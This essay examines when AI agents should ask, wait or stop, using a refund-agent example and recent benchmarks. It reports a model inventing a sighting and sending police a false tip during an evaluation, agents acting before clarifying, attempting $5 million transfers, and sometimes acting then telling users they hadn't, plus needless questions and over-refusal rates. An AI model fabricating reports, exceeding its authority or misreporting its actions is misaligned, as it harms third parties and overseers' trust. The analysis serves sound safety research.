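According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. The police called the delay, usually reported as two months, "unacceptable".

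The police hadn't read the tip either. They searched their records and found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A spam filter kept the harm small, but neither Anthropic nor the model had any reason to count on one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this case among several that had "minimal real-world impact". A tip that reached a detective could have wasted days of work or raised a family's hopes before anyone at Anthropic opened the log.

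Yue watched the agent while it worked, but nobody was watching here, and the only record stayed in a log until someone read it. Scheduled office work can run the same way. A monthly refund agent might accurately log each wrong payment, and the first person to read the log might be an auditor the following spring.

The model arguably left one reading unresolved, since it did not treat a false witness statement as a destructive submission. But it invented the sighting, and did so on a single web page, so the case provides almost no evidence about errors that build up across several systems.

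Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Without a connection, a form that the model fills in during a test reaches nobody, even if the logs are read much later. A company can't disconnect a refund agent in the same way, because the agent needs the payment service to issue refunds.

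## When an agent should ask, wait or stop

A refund agent has to stay connected to the payment service, so the company must decide which doubts should hold up a payment. An agent that asked about everything would finish very little, and one that never asked would sometimes pay the wrong customers. A simple rule balances these costs. The agent should ask when

$$pL > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, $L$ is the loss an answer would prevent, and $c$ is the loss from asking, including the person's time and any delay.

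Suppose the outage of 30 November affected 1,200 active accounts, and the agent sees a 5% chance that the manager meant a different outage. A question takes up $5 worth of her time. The right decision depends on how many customers she wants to refund:

| | One refund | 1,200 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the reading is wrong | $40 | $48,000 |
| Average loss a question averts | $2 | $2,400 |
| Cost of the question | $5 | $5 |
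| Decision | Pay | Ask |
| Smallest doubt worth a question | 12.5% | 0.01% |

The agent is equally unsure in both cases, but in the batch one answer protects all 1,200 payments because they depend on the same reading. If the agent had a separate 5% doubt about each customer, each question would again prevent an average loss of only $2. Asking all 1,200 questions would cost $6,000 and prevent an average loss of $2,400.

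$L$ can also be smaller than the amount at stake. If half the wrongly paid customers would return the money, $L$ falls to $24,000. If the agent is about to leave customers out, the company can pay them later, so going ahead loses little. If the manager doesn't know the answer either, asking averts no loss.

If nobody is available to answer, an agent issuing refunds should wait, because refunds can usually be delayed an hour without harming anyone. When there is a deadline, the agent should compare the expected gain from acting with the expected loss. Suppose it has to pay wages by noon, paying on time is worth $2,000 to the company, and a wrong reading would lose $30,000. If the probability of a wrong reading, $p$, is 5%, the expected gain from paying is $1,900 and the expected loss is $1,500, so the agent should pay. If $p$ is 10%, the expected gain is $1,800 and the expected loss is $3,000,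 so the agent should stop and leave the payments to a person.

### Tests of the rule

Many systems instead have the agent ask until its confidence passes a fixed threshold, whatever is at stake. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared this with a general form of the rule, in which the value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The value of asking a question is $\sum_y p(y)V(b_y) - V(b)$, where $V(b)$ is the expected result of the best action under the agent's current beliefs $b$, and $V(b_y)$ is the expected result of the best action after it hears the answer $y$, which has probability $p(y)$. The agent should ask when this value exceeds the burden of asking. If there are two possible readings and the answer always settles which is right, the value is $pL$, where $p$ is the probability that the reading the agent would otherwise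 act on is wrong, and $L$ is the loss from acting on it when it is wrong. If every answer would lead to the same action, asking has no value, however unsure the agent is.

In one test, the agent earned 1 point for guessing an animal or 10 for diagnosing a patient, and each question carried the same penalty in both tasks. An agent using the rule kept asking about the patient for several rounds after a threshold would have stopped it. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule did badly when the penalty was high. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0, so the model evidently overestimated how much its questions would help.

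*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on simulated cooking tasks. The method satisfied 56 to 59% of the users' preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, the agent asked less when the user could correct its answer afterwards. That makes sense for an answer on a screen, which is easy to correct, but it doesn't justify asking less before a payment.

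### When the agent doesn't know it is unsure

The rule depends on $p$, and agents estimate their own reliability poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models predict whether agents built on the same model had solved 100 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but its actual success rate was 22%. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered its confidence, but GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence fell about equally for correct and incorrect work, so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart.

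Such overconfidence may do little harm in a large batch. With 1,200 refunds, an agent would have to underestimate a 5% doubt by a factor of 480 before the rule allowed it to pay without asking. Gemini's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%, but a 1% doubt about $48,000 is still an expected loss of $480, so the agent would have to ask.

The rule fails completely when the agent has no doubt. An agent that searches the log for November in UTC finds one outage and has no reason to suspect another. Its $p$ is zero, so its expected loss is also zero, however large the possible loss.

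Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for predicting whether it would complete household tasks in a text-based simulation. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But the model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A refund agent with this training might learn that refund batches often go wrong but not notice that today's batch is based on the wrong outage.

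### How often agents stop when they should

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one respect. In one version, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the other, a problem such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a failed tool makes the action unjustified, and the agent should refuse or ask. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

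The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. These scores understate how often the models behaved correctly, because a model had to get both tasks in a pair right. On average, the models got 80.6% of the tasks that called for action right and 59.1% of those that called for stopping. Opus 4.7 was the best at stopping, at 79.0%, but it completed only 76.5% of the tasks that called for action, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

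Under the rule, agents should hesitate more before changing something than before writing a report, but these models declined about equally often, in 63.0% of cases when the task would change something and 62.0% when it only called for information. In 74% of failures where the problem emerged during the run, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output. In 2.6% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent acted and then told the user it hadn't.

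In one case, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B each tried to send a $5 million bank transfer. GPT-OSS 120B named the recipient as "IRS Tax Department". The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

Each model attempted each task once, and newer models may do better. Software generated the tasks, though three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged at least 94% of them well designed.

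*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers work closer to the refund task, involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models were told to ask if a request was ambiguous, yet they changed something before asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs. The rate was 10.6% when the target was largely isolated and 62.2% when related records were in several tools, which supports the argument about boundaries. But it was 76.1% for linked records such as email threads and recurring meetings, so ambiguity within one system can be just as dangerous. The rates for these three kinds of record each come from only 8 to 13 tasks.

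Counting completed tasks can hide such guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use first-person images to work out which item a user means on a website. In 20 of its 23 successful runs, one model, Terra, chose the item while at least two were still plausible. A company that looked only at the results would conclude that Terra rarely needed to ask.

### Needless and late questions

Agents that do ask often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), models doing computer tasks for simulated users asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. The phone agents tested in *iPrefBench* (2026) did better, as 60 to 77% of their questions were necessary. Adding a separate phase for questions raised the agents' success rate, but also the share of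 needless questions.

A user's answer can also introduce a mistake. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. The site had data only for 2024, but the simulated users replied 2025 or 2026, and every run failed. The agent completed the original version of the task without asking anything.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a score that penalised both needless questions and silent guesses. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in subjects outside its training.

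The value of missing information also depends on when the agent gets it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it partway through. On one set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, could wait until about halfway.

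The paper says that clarifying anything after the midpoint is worse than never asking, but its own results on programming tasks contradict this. Agents that learned a missing constraint 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. The amount of work that the agent can no longer revise probably matters more than the midpoint. Gulati and colleagues put an upper limit on the value of an answer at time $t$:

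$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,(1-C(t))$$

$C(t)$ is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. For refunds, $C(t)$ is more useful as the share of payments already made, because the agent can repeat a search in seconds. An answer about the outage keeps its full value until the first payment. After 155 of 310 payments, it can prevent at most half the loss.

When several agents share a task, one agent can sometimes answer another's question. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask one of them a brief question before the work continues. It raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points on five tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The gain of up to 4.69 points reported in the abstract came from using GPT-5 to ask the questions instead. On one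 mathematics test, AgentAsk made the system 8% slower and 4.9% more expensive, while GPT-5 made it 29% slower and 34% more expensive.

Asking one question resolved 82.5% of the cases where a message left out a detail, but only 58.3% of those where agents used the same name for different things, which is the error most like confusing two customers called Harbor Dental. A case counted as resolved if the system found no need to ask again, so the answer could still have been wrong. Another agent may be able to supply a missing currency unit, but it can't determine which outage the manager meant.

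### Safeguards that don't need the agent to notice

Some safeguards work even if the agent is certain and wrong, because ordinary software or a person applies them to every action. The table compares these safeguards with the four premises: (1) agents leave readings unresolved, (2) later steps build on those readings, (3) some actions are irreversible, and (4) nobody who could notice the error reads the work before the agent commits it.

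| Safeguard | How it works | Premise it breaks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The agent prepares an email or payment, and a person sends it | 4, if the person reads it | Mistakes the draft doesn't show, such as missing customers |
| Delayed release | Software holds the action for a set time, during which a person can cancel it | 4, if someone reads the work in that time | Mistakes nobody looks for before the delay ends |
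| Small first batch | Software releases ten payments and holds the rest until someone has checked them | 4, for the rest | Mistakes in the first ten, and rare ones that those ten don't include |
| Spending cap | Software refuses payments above a limit | 2, above the limit | Wrong payments of a normal size |
| Payee-name check | Software compares the intended name with the name on the receiving account | 2, if the names differ | A wrong customer with the right name |
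| Duplicate key | The payment service won't pay twice for requests with the same key | 2, for repeats | The first wrong payment, and repeats with a new key |

None of these makes premise 1 or 3 false. The agent's reading is still unresolved, and a payment is still hard to recover once sent.

Of the six entries, only the one for duplicate keys is based on measurements, which come from Li's tests. The other five are based on how each safeguard works. For example, a first batch can easily miss rare mistakes. If 1% of the customers on a list don't belong there, a random batch of ten has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

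### The safeguards in the refund task

Suppose the agent makes three mistakes in one run. It picks the outage of 12 November and prepares to refund 310 customers who had no problem on the 30th, at a cost of $12,400. It crashes after 100 payments and restarts without a record of them, which would add $4,000 in duplicate refunds. It also chooses the wrong contact for three of the emails.

At 10:03, just before the first payment, the agent has no doubt about the outage, so it won't ask on its own. The company can set its software to make the agent ask the manager before paying any batch worth more than, say, $1,000. The question should give the date of the outage, the meaning of "active", the number of customers and the total. The manager remembers a Monday night at the end of the month, so "12 November" should look wrong to her. Asking would prevent $12,400 of the $16,400 loss, or 76%.

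If she misses the date, a spending cap won't help. The correct batch is 1,200 refunds worth $48,000, so any cap that allows it also allows the wrong batch. A cap of $40 per customer would still block a $4,000 refund caused by confusing dollars with cents.

A first batch of ten limits the loss to $400 if the person checking it knows which outage the manager meant. Someone who only compares the names with the incident log will approve the batch, because all ten customers did lose service on 12 November.

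If the agent holds the other 300 payments until noon, the manager has another chance to notice the date when she reads its summary at 11:00, and she then has an hour to cancel the payments. The only harm to customers is a couple of hours' wait. The same delay would achieve nothing for a scheduled job whose log nobody reads until spring.

If the payments do go out, duplicate keys stop the restarted agent from paying the first 100 customers again, which saves the remaining $4,000. This depends on ordinary software, not the model, building the keys. A payee-name check adds little protection for card refunds but would matter for bank transfers.

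The emails go out last, but a draft is more useful if the manager sees it before the first payment. Each email states the date of the outage, so a single draft could show her that the agent has the wrong outage. She is unlikely to read all 310 drafts, so she probably won't catch the three wrong contacts. Software could check that each contact belongs to the refunded account. That would stop an email to the Denver practice about Boston's refund, but not one to the wrong person at the Boston practice.

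### Two objections

Asking one question per batch keeps most of the time saved by automation. If a clerk needs two minutes to issue a refund by hand, 310 refunds take more than ten hours, and a two-minute question gives up very little of that saving. The agent can also keep working while it waits, by drafting emails or checking whether anyone has already had a refund. Requiring a person to approve each of 620 actions would remove the benefit of automation, and Babu and Indukuri's entity gate shows that even a targeted check can stop a lot of correct work.

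The objection is stronger if agents decide for themselves when to ask, since so many of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* were needless. Requiring agents to ask only above a certain amount avoids some needless questions, but it also interrupts batches that have nothing wrong with them.

The other objection is that people approve without reading. This approval fatigue is a real risk, and questions that can be answered with "yes" make it more likely. When the agent has found two outages, it can ask the manager to choose between the dates, which a simple "yes" would not answer. But it is uncertain how many managers would choose carefully, because the cooking tests and Gulati and colleagues' study used simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name trials with real people as an important next step.

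If the agent picks the wrong outage 5% of the time, the average loss is $620 per batch, so a $5 question to the manager pays for itself even if she catches only one wrong date in a hundred. But nearly all the wrong batches would still go out at that rate. Duplicate keys and spending caps work whether or not she is paying attention, but neither would stop the agent from refunding the wrong 310 customers.
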